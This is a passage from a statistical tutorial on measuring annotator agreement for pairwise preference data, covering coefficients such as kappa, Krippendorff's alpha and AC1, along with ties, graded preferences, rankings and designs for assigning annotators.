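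When Ana and Ben see the responses in opposite orders, their raw labels match only on the eight prompts where they preferred different responses. Raw agreement across all prompts is 50%, and since each of them chooses left about half the time, every coefficient is about zero. Two people with identical preferences would get the same result. If the software always showed Ben the reverse of Ana's order, raw agreement would be 16% and the coefficients about −0.68.

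When agreement is suspiciously close to 50%, it helps to calculate it separately for comparisons that annotators saw in the same order and those they saw in opposite orders. Figures like 84% for the same order and 16% for opposite orders mean that the labels have not been converted from the position of the chosen response to its identity.

Showing everyone the same order avoids this mistake but can make agreement look too high. Suppose two annotators ignore the responses and each click on the left one 70% of the time. If they see the same order, they choose the same response 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If the software shuffles the order separately for each of them, they match 50% of the time, which is the rate expected by chance. It is therefore safer to randomise the order for each annotator, store it with the label, and convert the labels from positions to responses before calculating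 agreement.

### Coding by system or by an arbitrary name

Once the labels refer to responses, the project still has to name the responses. Ana and Ben's table uses "new" and "old", which is coding by system. The alternative is to randomly call one response A and the other B for each prompt, using the same names for both annotators. If both annotators saw the same random order, "first" and "second" can serve as these names, as long as neither annotator tends to favour one side.

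Renaming the responses does not change who agreed with whom, so percent agreement stays at 84%. But the new system is now A about half the time, so q and expected agreement are both close to ½. Every coefficient becomes about 2 × 0.84 − 1 = 0.68.

Coin tosses will not give exactly 50%. With 100 prompts and this much agreement, q will usually fall between 41% and 59%, which moves the coefficients by only about 0.01. A project can remove even that by entering each comparison twice, once with the new system as A and once with the old system as A:

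| | Ben prefers A | Ben prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers A | 84 | 16 | 100 |
| Ana prefers B | 16 | 84 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

There are still only 100 comparisons, so any confidence interval has to be based on 100 and not 200.

| Coefficient | Expected agreement by system | Value by system | Expected agreement, both orders | Value, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
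| Bennett's S | 50% | 0.68 | 50% | 0.68 |
| Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa | 82% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.68 |
| Cohen's kappa | 82% | 0.11 | 50% | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 81.9% | 0.12 | 49.9% | 0.68 |
| AC1 | 18% | 0.80 | 50% | 0.68 |

Neither 0.11 nor 0.68 is a mistake. They answer different questions, which are easiest to see by asking how well Ana's choice predicts Ben's.

Ben preferred the old system on 2 of the 10 prompts where Ana preferred it (20%), and on 8 of the 90 where she preferred the new one (9%). The difference, 0.11, equals kappa because Ana and Ben favour the new system equally often. When labels are coded by system, kappa therefore measures how much the annotators agree about which prompts are exceptions to their general preference for the new system. Here they barely agree.

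In the table with both orders, Ben prefers A on 84% of the entries where Ana does and on 16% of those where she doesn't, a difference of 0.68. With this coding, the difference measures how well someone who doesn't know which system wrote which response could predict one person's choice from another's.

The same contrast appears in the vote shares. Ana and Ben's table is exactly what we would expect if 80% of people preferred the new system on half the prompts and everyone preferred it on the other half. With arbitrary names, the expected coefficient is the average of (2p − 1)², which measures how one-sided opinion is on each prompt. Here it is the average of 0.36 and 1, or 0.68. With coding by system, the expected value of pi is the variance of p divided by q(1 − q), which measures how much opinion differs from prompt to prompt. This ratio is close to the health researchers' definition of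 reliability in the first section. Here the vote shares are each 0.1 away from their average of 0.9, so pi is 0.01 / 0.09, or 0.11.

A developer who wants to know whether two people would pick the same response for a reward model's training data needs the figure for arbitrary names. A developer deciding which prompts the old system handles better, so as to send them there, needs the figure by system. A value of 0.11 indicates that these labels give little guidance on which prompts those are, and if the vote shares are as above, the old system doesn't handle any of the prompts better.

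Naming the responses in other ways would give other values of kappa. Suppose the new system wrote the longer response on 75 of the prompts. Counted by length, Ana and Ben both chose the longer response 63 times and the shorter one 21 times, with 8 splits each way. Agreement is still 84%, but expected agreement is 59% and kappa is 0.61. A kappa for preference labels therefore means little without a description of how the responses were named.

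### The prevalence paradox

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high. This happens when one label is very common, because the agreement expected by chance is then so high that there is little room to exceed it. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes this as one of two paradoxes. The other is that kappa can rise when annotators differ more in how often they use each label. In one example, it rose from 0.20 to 0.31.

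The problem still occurs in recent projects. In *PairPref* (2026), which tests when language models should use what they remember about a user's preferences, two annotators checked the test materials. On one set of judgements they agreed 97.75% of the time, but the agreement expected from their label frequencies was 97.77%, so kappa was −0.01. In another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs and the other accepted 199, which makes kappa zero. When both annotators give every item the same label, expected agreement is 100% and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

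Artstein and Poesio think the low values are justified. Reliable labels should distinguish between categories, but when one category is very common, annotators can agree often without doing so. Their agreement on the rare cases shows whether they can tell the categories apart.

Gwet thinks kappa and pi overestimate chance agreement because they treat every label as a possible guess. The paper tests this with simulated raters who guess on some items and are always right on the rest. The true value is the agreement left after removing matches due to guessing. When 95% of items belonged to one category and both raters guessed 5% of the time, kappa and pi averaged 32% to 40% below the true value, S was 4% to 5% below it, and AC1 was within 1% of it.

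That is good evidence for AC1 if annotators behave like those raters. Preference annotators often don't, since a comparison may have no right answer. An uneven split of labels is also weak evidence that people were paying attention. Suppose two annotators never read the responses, and each independently picks the longer one 90% of the time. They match 82% of the time. If their choices are coded as "longer" or "shorter", kappa is zero, but AC1 is 0.78 and S is 0.64, so neither would reveal the problem.

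Kappa by system has its own practical weakness because it depends on very few comparisons. If Ana and Ben had both preferred the old system on 4 prompts instead of 2, and both preferred the new one on 80 instead of 82, agreement would still be 84% but kappa would be 0.24 instead of 0.11. Anyone interested in the exceptions, where the old system is preferred, needs to find more of them before drawing conclusions.

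Researchers who only want to know whether people choose the same response can get rid of the paradox by renaming the two responses at random. They can't do this with "ill" and "healthy" in a medical study, because prevalence there is a fact about the patients.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's u

A coefficient designed for paired comparisons predates all six above. Kendall and Babington Smith (1940), in *On the Method of Paired Comparisons*, considered judges who each compare every possible pair from a set of objects. Their coefficient of agreement, u, doesn't depend on which object in a pair comes first.

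*The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020), a study of augmented reality on handheld devices, used u to measure whether participants agreed about colours. For m judges and n objects, the formula is

u = 2Σ / [C(m, 2) × C(n, 2)] − 1,

where C(m, 2) = m(m − 1)/2 is the number of pairs of judges and C(n, 2) is the number of pairs of objects. To find Σ, take each pair of objects, count the pairs of judges who preferred the same one, and add up the counts.

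The denominator is the number of times two judges could have agreed, so dividing Σ by it gives the mean pairwise agreement, A, and u = 2A − 1. For two options, u equals Bennett's S, and it also equals kappa when the project counts each comparison in both orders.

Preference datasets usually have many prompts with two responses each, rather than one set of objects compared in every combination. The formula still works if N, the number of comparisons, replaces C(n, 2). For Ana and Ben, who agreed on 84 of 100 comparisons, u = 2 × 84 / (1 × 100) − 1 = 0.68. When Ana, Ben and Carla labelled ten comparisons in the first section, 18 of their 30 pairs of labels matched, so u = 2 × 18 / 30 − 1 = 0.20.

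The highest value of u is 1. The lowest depends on the number of annotators, m, because when three or more annotators choose between two options, at least two of them must agree. The minimum is −1/(m − 1) if m is even and −1/m if m is odd, which gives −1 for two annotators, −0.33 for three or four, and −0.20 for five.

A significance test can also show whether u is higher than chance would produce. In an example from Real Statistics' *Kendall’s coefficient of agreement u for paired comparisons*, eight food critics compare all ten pairs of five factors in choosing a restaurant, such as price and location. The agreement is significant (p = 0.003), but u is only about 0.24, which corresponds to 62% agreement between pairs of critics. The significant result shows only that the critics were not all choosing at random.

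Kendall and Babington Smith also proposed a measure of how consistent one person's choices are, which Bobák and colleagues used in their map study. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has made a circular set of choices. The measure is 1 if there are no such circles and falls towards 0 as their number approaches the maximum. It can help identify careless annotators, though circles also appear when the options are nearly equal. Each person must compare every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt, so the measure cannot be used on ordinary data with two responses per prompt.

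### Choosing and reporting a coefficient

For most preference data with two options, it is best to report percent agreement (A) together with 2A − 1, labeled S or u. Anyone can check the conversion, and the result does not depend on what the project calls the responses. If the number of labels varies, the project should also say how it averaged them.

To check whether annotators also agree about which prompts favour the less popular system, the project should add Krippendorff's alpha, coded by system. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing labels, and it does not rise just because the annotators have different leanings. The report should also give each system's share of the labels, or the full table if there are only two annotators. AC1 is harder to justify for preference labels. A project that reports it should explain why an uneven split means less guessing, and should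 not choose it because it gives the highest number.

Agreement can be compared between projects or methods only when they use the same labels and the same coding. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five annotators were unanimous on 42.4% of pairs when they chose between two images, but gave identical scores to only 5.7% of images when they rated them from 1 to 5. Those figures aren't comparable, because five possible scores leave more room to differ than three possible outcomes (either image wins, or a tie). The researchers therefore converted the scores into outcomes for the same 612 pairs and calculated Fleiss' kappa for both methods. Kappa was 0.37 for direct choices and 0.31 for converted scores, a much smaller gap.

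A complete report for Ana and Ben would fit in three sentences: "Two annotators independently labelled 100 comparisons; we randomised response order separately for each annotator and converted each label to the chosen response. They chose the same response in 84% of comparisons (S = 0.68). When we coded the labels by system, 90% favoured the new system and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12."

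## Measuring agreement with ties, degrees of preference and longer lists of responses

So far, Ana and Ben have had to choose one of two responses. Many projects also let annotators call a tie, say how much better one response is, or choose among several. The formula (A − E) / (1 − E) still works for such labels, but the project has to decide whether similar labels, such as "tie" and "slightly better", count as partial agreement.

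### What a tie can mean

An annotator who calls a tie may think the responses are equally good, may not care about the differences, or may be unable to judge. With the two answers about Paris, Ana might call a tie because both name the right city, Ben because he likes detail and brevity equally, and Carla because she can't tell whether the date is right. Their labels would match even though their opinions of the answers differ.

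Votes on public sites give mixed evidence about whether ties indicate equal quality. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three sets of votes from Arena, in which users called a draw 30% to 40% of the time. Draws were about as common between models with similar ratings as between models further apart, except at the widest gaps, where they were slightly rarer. They were about 1.4 times as likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated as very easy or highly objective. This makes sense, since weak and strong models can both correctly answer easy factual questions, such as what the capital of France is.

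*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports the opposite, that pairs of models with closer results had more ties (a correlation of −0.575 between the tie rate and the winning margin). Both findings could be right, because this correlation is between averages over many votes on each pair of models. Averaging smooths out the differences between prompts and makes the effect of the models easier to see.

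The tie rate also depends on the question. In *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. They called a tie on 94.6% of safety judgements, probably because most responses were harmless, but on only 13.8% of judgements of overall quality. When they judged which response sounded more human, the tie rate was 2.5% in Hindi and 95.1% in French. A gap that large probably reflects how the annotators used the tie option more than how the responses differed. The dataset has only one label per comparison, so it can't show whether a second French speaker would have called the same ties.

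Ties are easier to interpret when annotators can choose between "both good", "both bad" and "can't tell". The Russian dataset REPA, which Mikhailov and colleagues list among earlier resources, distinguishes "both good" from "both bad". A project should treat "can't tell" as a missing label, because it is not an opinion about the responses.

### What forcing a choice gains and loses

Forcing annotators to choose can bring out slight preferences. Hui and Berberich asked crowd workers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search (*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, 2021). Fleiss' kappa was 0.498 when workers had to choose and 0.253 when they could also call the pages equivalent, which they did 39% of the time. Given how often workers used each label, those values correspond to roughly 75% and 51% agreement.

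If everyone who wanted to call a tie had instead chosen a page at random, agreement in the forced version would have been at most about 68%. It was actually 75%, which suggests that many workers leaned towards one page and that allowing ties had kept this from showing in the labels. The two versions may have attracted different workers, though, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

A coarse rating scale can hide preferences in the same way. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model judge gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where one was better by the study's reference standard. When the judge compared the same responses directly, it named a winner 97.9% of the time, with 78.5% accuracy.

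But people also report preferences between identical samples. Christensen, Ennis and colleagues note in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* that a sizable proportion of people do this even when they could say they have no preference. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs*, a majority of consumers did so. A project could estimate how often this happens by including some comparisons whose responses differ only trivially.

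Forced choice also loses information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose 60 of 100 people choose response A and 40 choose B. They may all really prefer the response they chose. Or 20 may prefer A, while the other 80 would be happy with either and split evenly. The labels are the same in both cases, but only in the second could a developer use A without disappointing anyone.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues prove a general version of this point in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025). They use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a person could reasonably give more than one rating. Infinitely many patterns of opinion fit the same forced choices unless the available labels cover those cases.

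They also tested the practical consequences on 11 rating tasks with nine language models as judges. The judge that best matched people's forced choices could perform up to 31% worse than the one selected by comparing all the ratings each person considered reasonable. However, Guerdan and colleagues had only forced choices from people and simulated the fuller answers under a range of assumptions. The tasks also concerned properties such as relevance and toxicity rather than preference. The experiments show that forced choice can mislead, but not how often it does so with preference labels.

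Their main advice is to offer a tie option and tell annotators exactly when to use it. A project that already has forced choices can ask annotators to label a small sample with and without that option. In the simulations, a sample of 100 items was enough to recover most of the benefit.

Another compromise is to record the tie and then ask which response the annotator would choose if they had to. In *SAM Audio* (2025), listeners scored two audio clips side by side and then answered a similar tie-breaking question. Agreement was higher than with scores alone or a preference question alone. Scoring and tie-breaking together took about two minutes per item, compared with one minute for the preference question.

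### One table, four results

Suppose Ana and Ben label another 100 comparisons, this time with a tie option. The project named the responses A and B at random.

| | Ben prefers A | Ben calls a tie | Ben prefers B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana prefers A | 32 | 6 | 2 | 40 |
| Ana calls a tie | 6 | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Ana prefers B | 2 | 6 | 32 | 40 |
| Total | 40 | 20 | 40 | 100 |

They gave the same label on 72 comparisons and opposite preferences on 4. On the other 24, one called a tie and the other named a winner. If they had labelled at random with the same frequencies, they would have matched on 0.4² + 0.2² + 0.4² = 36% of comparisons. One would have called a tie while the other named a winner on 4 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 32%, and they would have had opposite preferences on the remaining 32%.

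When one annotator calls a tie and the other prefers a response, ordinary kappa counts this as complete disagreement. Weighted kappa gives partial credit based on how far apart the two labels are on the scale A, tie, B. Linear weights give a credit of 1 − d/2, where d is the number of steps between the labels, so a tie and a preference get half credit. Quadratic weights give 1 − (d/2)², which is three quarters in the same case. Researchers can also drop every comparison that either annotator called a tie.

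| Treatment of ties | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 72% | 36% | 0.36 / 0.64 = 0.56 |
| Linear weights | 72% + ½ × 24% = 84% | 36% + ½ × 32% = 52% | 0.32 / 0.48 = 0.67 |
| Quadratic weights | 72% + ¾ × 24% = 90% | 36% + ¾ × 32% = 60% | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |
| Ties dropped | 64 / 68 = 94% | 50% | 0.44 / 0.50 = 0.88 |

The same 100 pairs of labels therefore give values from 0.56 to 0.88. Two studies that treated ties differently could report these figures and appear to have very different annotators. Their kappas can't be compared unless someone recalculates both with the same rule, which requires the full tables.

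Even that would not be enough if only one study had offered a tie option. If Ana and Ben had been forced to choose, and had each tossed a coin whenever they would have called a tie, they would have matched on 64 + 8/2 + 24/2 = 80 comparisons, for a kappa of 0.60. Kappa would have been higher if they had leaned the same way on those comparisons, but the table doesn't show whether they would have.

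The highest figure, 0.88, leaves out the most comparisons, and the 32 it omits are probably the closest ones. It is still useful for judging how often Ana and Ben name the same winner when both name one. To measure how well they agree on when to call a tie, the project can merge "A" and "B" into a single label, "not a tie". Agreement is then 76% and expected agreement is 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so kappa is only 0.25. Ana and Ben largely agree about winners but not about which comparisons are ties, and readers couldn't learn this from any one of the four figures in the table.

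Annotators can differ widely in how readily they call a tie. Among the 15 experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%, and those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group. Each annotator's tie rate is therefore worth reporting along with the overall rate.

Ties also complicate turning labels into scores for whole systems. Projects often count a tie as half a vote for each side. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which people called a tie whenever the difference was below a threshold. Counting ties as half-votes narrowed the confidence intervals but made the estimated differences too small. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by contrast, dropping ties made the gaps between models look easier to detect than they were.

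A better option is to model ties directly, as *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* does with Davidson's extension of Bradley–Terry. If responses A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probabilities of A, B and a tie are proportional to e^(r_A), e^(r_B) and ν × e^((r_A + r_B)/2), where ν is larger when people call ties more readily. With ν = 1, two responses with equal scores would tie a third of the time. If A scored 2 points higher, the probabilities would be about 67% for A, 9% for B and 24% for a tie.

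### Slightly better and much better

Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" raise the same problem as ties, but on a scale with more levels. MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference both record the strength of each preference. Weighted kappa can handle such labels, but the usual weights don't account for whether annotators chose the same response, which matters most in preference data.

Suppose two projects use four labels: A much better, A slightly better, B slightly better and B much better. In both projects, two annotators each label the same 100 comparisons, use each label 25 times and agree on 60 comparisons. In the strength project, all 40 disagreements are between "slightly" and "much" for the same response. In the direction project, all 40 are between "A slightly better" and "B slightly better".

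| | Strength project | Direction project |
|---|---|---|
| Same preferred response | 100% | 60% |
| Unweighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Linear weights, equal steps | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Quadratic weights, equal steps | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Linear weights, labels scored −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Quadratic weights, labels scored −2, −1, 1, 2 | 0.92 | 0.68 |

If the labels are equally spaced, every disagreement in both projects is one step wide, so kappa can't distinguish them. Scoring the labels −2, −1, 1 and 2 leaves a gap where a tie would be, which makes a change of winner count for more. Even then, with linear weights, a disagreement between "slightly A" and "slightly B" counts only twice as much as one between "slightly A" and "much A". A developer who trains a reward model only on which response won might consider the difference in strength irrelevant.

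The weights therefore can't be calculated and depend on a judgement about which disagreements matter. Quadratic weights usually give the higher figure, so researchers may be tempted to choose them after seeing the results. It is safer to fix the weights in advance and report separately how often annotators preferred the same response.

Krippendorff's alpha has versions for ordered labels. Interval alpha uses the squared difference between numerical scores, so for two annotators it is almost the same as quadratic-weighted kappa. For Ana and Ben's table with ties, interval alpha is 0.75. It assumes that the steps between labels are equal, or at least that the scores chosen for the labels reflect the sizes of the steps.

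Ordinal alpha takes the distances from the data instead. The distance between two points on the scale is the number of labels between them, plus half the labels at each of the two points. Suppose 5% of labels are "much better" for each side and 45% are "slightly better" for each side. The distance from "much A" to "slightly A" is then 25% of the labels, and from "slightly A" to "slightly B" it is 45%. If the shares were reversed, with 45% "much" and 5% "slightly" on each side, those distances would be 25% and 5%. Two annotators who slightly preferred different responses would then count as nearly agreeing, because few people used those labels.

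Gwet's AC2 extends AC1 to weighted labels. Its expected agreement is

E = W / [k(k − 1)] × Σ s(1 − s),

where k is the number of possible labels, s is each label's share of the total, and W is the sum of the weights over all k² cells of the table. For Ana and Ben with quadratic weights, W is 6 and E is 0.64, so AC2 is (0.90 − 0.64) / 0.36 = 0.72, close to the weighted kappa of 0.75.

Weighted kappa and AC2, like kappa and AC1, can differ widely when one label dominates, as ties do in Mikhailov and colleagues' safety labels. Suppose two annotators both call a tie on 90 of 100 comparisons, both prefer A on one and both prefer B on another. On the remaining 8, one annotator calls a tie and the other picks a winner, split evenly by which annotator calls the tie and which response the other prefers. Quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.33 and AC2 is 0.98. Weighted agreement is 98% for both, but the agreement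 expected by chance is 97% for kappa and 11% for AC2.

### Choosing the best of four

Some projects show annotators four responses and ask for the best. The expected agreement from random choice is 25%, so if Ana and Ben choose the same response on 60 of 100 prompts, the coefficient is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.47. With two responses, 60% agreement would give 0.20.

Expected agreement is 25% when the project assigns names to the responses at random for each prompt. If the names stand for four systems instead, and all annotators favor the same system, choosing it 70% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time, expected agreement rises to 52% and kappa falls to 0.17.

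As with two responses, agreement can be low even when there is a clear favourite. If four responses are the favourites of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the population, two people chosen at random will have the same favourite only 30% of the time.

Converting each choice into three pairwise preferences, one for the winner over each of the other responses, inflates agreement. When Ana and Ben choose the same response, all three pairs match. When they choose different responses, the only pair they have both judged is the one between their two favourites, and they disagree on it. The 60 matching prompts therefore contribute 180 matches, and the other 40 contribute 40 mismatches. Agreement becomes 180 / 220 = 82%, and the coefficient rises from 0.47 to 0.64, even though Ana and Ben's choices have not changed.

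### Agreement between full rankings

Annotators can also rank every response from best to worst. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting the pairs of responses that both annotators put in the same order, subtracting the pairs they put in opposite orders and dividing by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 for reversed rankings to 1 for identical ones.

Suppose Ana ranks four responses W, X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them X, W, Y, Z. They agree on the order of five of the six pairs, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67. This is the same as 2A − 1, where A is the proportion of pairs they agree on. A version called tau-b adjusts for ties.

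Kendall's W measures agreement among several annotators. To calculate it, add up the ranks each response received, find how far each total is from the average total, and sum the squares of those differences. Then

W = 12 × (sum of squares) / [m²(n³ − n)]

for m annotators and n responses. If Carla ranks the same four responses A, C, B, D, the rank totals are 4 for A, 6 for B, 8 for C and 12 for D. Their average is 7.5, the sum of squares is 35, and W is 12 × 35 / (9 × 60) = 0.78.

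W can't be negative, and it isn't corrected for chance. Random rankings give an average W of 1/m, which is 0.33 for three annotators and 0.20 for five. To remove this baseline, a project can calculate (mW − 1) / (m − 1). When there are no ties, this equals the average Spearman correlation between pairs of annotators' rankings. For Ana, Ben and Carla, it is 0.67.

The pairs in a ranking are not independent, because someone who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. With four responses, the six pairs in a random ranking measure agreement about as precisely as four independent pairs would. With nine responses, the 36 pairs are only about as precise as 14 independent ones. A confidence interval that treats every pair as a separate comparison will therefore be too narrow. A simple remedy is to resample whole prompts, keeping each prompt's pairs together.

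Judging each pair separately removes the logical constraint but leaves some dependence between pairs. In *PRIMEAPE*, for example, annotators compared up to ten pairs made from the same five responses, so one unusually bad response would affect up to four of them.

Ties make it harder to build a ranking from separate comparisons. Hui and Berberich combined several workers' labels on each pair of pages and checked whether groups of three pages had a consistent order. When workers had to choose one page from each pair, 96% of the groups were consistent. When workers could also choose a tie, 98% of groups without ties were consistent, but only 32% of groups with at least two ties were. If A ties with B and B ties with C, the small differences may add up to a clear preference for A over C, so a project shouldn't assume that A and C would also tie.

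### Comparing responses or rating them one at a time

Annotators can also score each response separately instead of comparing responses, and the scores imply an order. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* compares the two methods. Fifteen experts in Chinese painting, five for each of three categories, judged 150 paintings on five qualities such as composition and colour. Each expert first rated every painting in their category from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, they compared 612 of the category's 1,225 possible pairs, with ties allowed. The study produced 3,750 ratings and 45,900 preference labels.

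When the ratings were converted to outcomes for the same pairs, Fleiss' kappa was modestly higher for direct choices than for the converted ratings. The gap was wider for full rankings of the 50 paintings in each category, where W was 0.795 for preferences and 0.697 for ratings. Correcting for the baseline of 0.20 changes these values to about 0.74 and 0.62.

The difference between the rankings overstates the advantage of a single preference label. For each quality, each expert compared a painting with others about 24 times but rated it only once. The kappa values are a fairer test because both methods contribute one outcome per pair. However, two paintings with the same score count as a tie even if the expert had a slight preference. The experts also made their comparisons after they had studied every painting, which may have helped them.

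Comparisons were also much slower, taking about 108 of the 115 expert-hours. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated at 0.860 with the full panel's preference ranking. Ratings from three experts correlated at 0.910 with the full panel's rating-based ranking and took about a fifth as long as one expert's comparisons. These correlations measure stability within each method, not which ranking is better. They still suggest that a project with little expert time should consider ratings from more people.

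Some annotators rate more generously than others, a problem that preferences largely avoid. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) reanalysed their own study, in which three Bangla speakers rated on a five-point scale how well emojis from eight language models captured the emotion of 290 sentences. All three rated every output, giving 6,960 ratings.

Correlations of 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17 between pairs of annotators were first reported as low but positive agreement. But correlation ignores whether one annotator tends to give higher ratings than another. If one always gave two points more than the other, their ratings would correlate perfectly but never match. The three annotators' average ratings were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31, and ordinal alpha, which penalises such differences, was only 0.014 (95% confidence interval −0.011 to 0.039). One pair with a correlation of 0.166 had an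 alpha of −0.109, slightly worse than chance.

Converting each annotator's ratings into preferences would remove the differences in generosity, but it probably wouldn't have made this study's ranking reliable, because the annotators also disagreed about which models were better. The Kendall correlations between their rankings of the eight models were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00, and leaving out one annotator changed the winner in two of the three cases. One annotator gave about a third of a point more for each extra emoji, and another showed no clear preference for longer outputs. Sadab and Sakhawat estimate that a reliable ranking would take 27 annotators with the same 290 sentences, and that with only three annotators, no number of sentences would be enough.

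## Assigning the same comparisons to several annotators

All three annotators in the emoji study rated every output, so Sadab and Sakhawat could compare any two annotators on the whole set. Most projects don't have the budget for this, so they assign most comparisons to only one annotator each and have several people label the rest. The choice of shared comparisons, and of the annotators who label them, determines what the agreement figure can show.

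### Six designs in order of cost

Suppose ten annotators have 3,600 comparisons to label. Labeling each comparison once would take 3,600 labels, but agreement couldn't be measured from them. Six kinds of overlap would require the following numbers of labels.

| Design | Example | Total labels | Comparisons each pair of annotators shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random share labelled twice | A second annotator labels a random 360 | 3,960 | 8 on average |
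| Common set | All ten label the same 40 | 3,960 | 40 |
| Rotating pairs | Each comparison goes to the next pair on a list of all 45 | 7,200 | 80 |
| Fixed teams | Two teams of five divide the comparisons | 18,000 | 1,800 within a team, none across teams |
| Balanced incomplete blocks | Each comparison goes to five people, in a balanced pattern | 18,000 | 800 |
| Fully crossed | All ten label everything | 36,000 | 3,600 |

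Labelling a random share twice is the simplest way to estimate average agreement, because the 360 comparisons are a fair sample of the whole job. Each annotator has about 72 shared comparisons, which is usually enough to notice someone who clicks at random but not enough to study particular pairs of annotators. In *Development and Evaluation of Machine Learning in Whole-Body Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, researchers randomly gave 93 of 188 cancer scans to a second experienced reader. The 18 readers form 153 pairs, so at least 60 pairs had no scan in common.

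The result also depends on which pair labels each comparison. Suppose eight of the ten annotators prefer the first response every time. If all ten labelled a comparison, 29 of the 45 pairs would match, or 64%. If only one pair labelled it, agreement would be either 0% or 100%. Over 360 comparisons, this variation alone gives the average agreement a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 2.5 percentage points.

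In *An Evaluation of the Impact of Design on the Analysis*, Gwet (2018) derives the corresponding term for kappa-type coefficients. The usual formulas for Cohen's kappa omit it because they assume that the same two people label everything. Gwet considers it "an abuse of language" to use the name Cohen's kappa when the pairs of annotators change.

A common set requires the same 360 extra labels in this example, but every pair of annotators shares 40 comparisons instead of 8. Each comparison in the set also gets ten labels, enough for a rough estimate of the vote share. But the 40 prompts may not represent the other 3,560. If the set happens to contain many close calls, agreement will be low even if the annotators work carefully.

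*Strengthening the Ties That Bind* (Myford, 2000), a study of a spoken English test, found that the choice of shared items matters. All the raters in a session scored six benchmark recordings in addition to their normal work. Every set of benchmarks tested was enough to place the raters on one scale, but recordings of the strongest speakers linked them most reliably and those of the weakest speakers least reliably. Preference data has no obvious equivalent of a strong speaker, but the usefulness of a small common set could depend just as much on which comparisons it contains.

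Even so, if most items get only one rating, DeMars, Shapovalov and Hathcoat (2023), in *Many-Facet Rasch Designs*, recommend having all raters rate a common set, which gave the most precise estimates of how strict each rater was. Preference projects could reasonably split their extra labels. For example, a second annotator could label 180 random comparisons and all ten could label another 20, which also takes 360 extra labels.

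Rotating the pairs of annotators spreads the overlap evenly. *Accuracy of performance-test linking based on a many-facet Rasch model* describes a simple algorithm that lists every possible pair of raters and gives each new item to the next pair on the list. The same method works for triples. Every pair labels the same number of comparisons together, so the project can find out, for example, that Ana and Ben agree with each other but seldom with Carla. However, two labels are too few to estimate the vote share for a single comparison.

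The rotation can also line up with a pattern in the prompts. If the prompts cycle through nine topics in a fixed order, a list of 45 pairs will give each pair the same topic every time, because 45 is a multiple of nine. Shuffling the comparisons first prevents this.

DeMars and colleagues found that, with two raters per item, estimates of raters' strictness were slightly less precise when raters shared one item with each of many other raters than when they shared many items with two others. If the goal is to find groups of raters with similar tastes, leaving most pairs of raters with no shared items would be a greater loss than this small drop in precision.

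Fixed teams are easy to organise, since each team receives its own batch. But if one team agrees more than another, the cause could be the people or the prompts. Giving a team more comparisons won't help if its members are unusual. In the two-tastes project from the second section, with its 80–20 split, a random team of five has about a one-in-three chance of 100% agreement, a 42% chance of 60% and a one-in-four chance of 40%, so no team's figure would match the true 68%.

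The Stanford toxicity dataset has this structure. Its 17,280 raters labelled 107,620 social media comments in batches of 20, with the same people labelling every comment in a batch. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, used the data to test how much this matters. They simulated one model that matched the human raters and another with 30% of its answers changed at random, and measured how many labels it took to tell the two apart by accuracy. They needed 500 labels when they ignored the batches and 2,500 when they kept each batch's raters together. They tried only a few label totals, so the true ratio could be anywhere between two and ten, but treating batched labels as independent still makes a dataset look more informative than it is.

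Balanced incomplete blocks use as many labels as the fixed teams in the table but mix the teams, so that every pair of annotators shares the same number of comparisons. If a annotators label N comparisons with K labels on each, each pair shares

N × K(K − 1) / [a(a − 1)]

comparisons. Here that is 3,600 × 20 / 90 = 800. In simulations of medical imaging studies, *Assigning readers to cases in imaging studies using balanced incomplete block designs* (2021) found that such designs could cut the reading by more than 40% compared with having everyone read everything. Standard errors usually rose by less than 20%.

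Giving annotators different sets of comparisons in a balanced pattern works well when labels are expensive. However, a balanced pattern doesn't exist for every combination of annotator and comparison numbers, and one person leaving halfway through will unbalance it. Because annotators see different comparisons, small differences in, for example, their tie rates may also come from the comparisons themselves.

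In a fully crossed design, every annotator labels every item. DICES-350, for example, has safety labels from 123 annotators on each of its 350 chatbot conversations, so all 7,503 possible pairs of annotators have 350 conversations in common. Researchers can use these labels to estimate agreement for any pair or demographic group, and the share of annotators who consider a given conversation unsafe.

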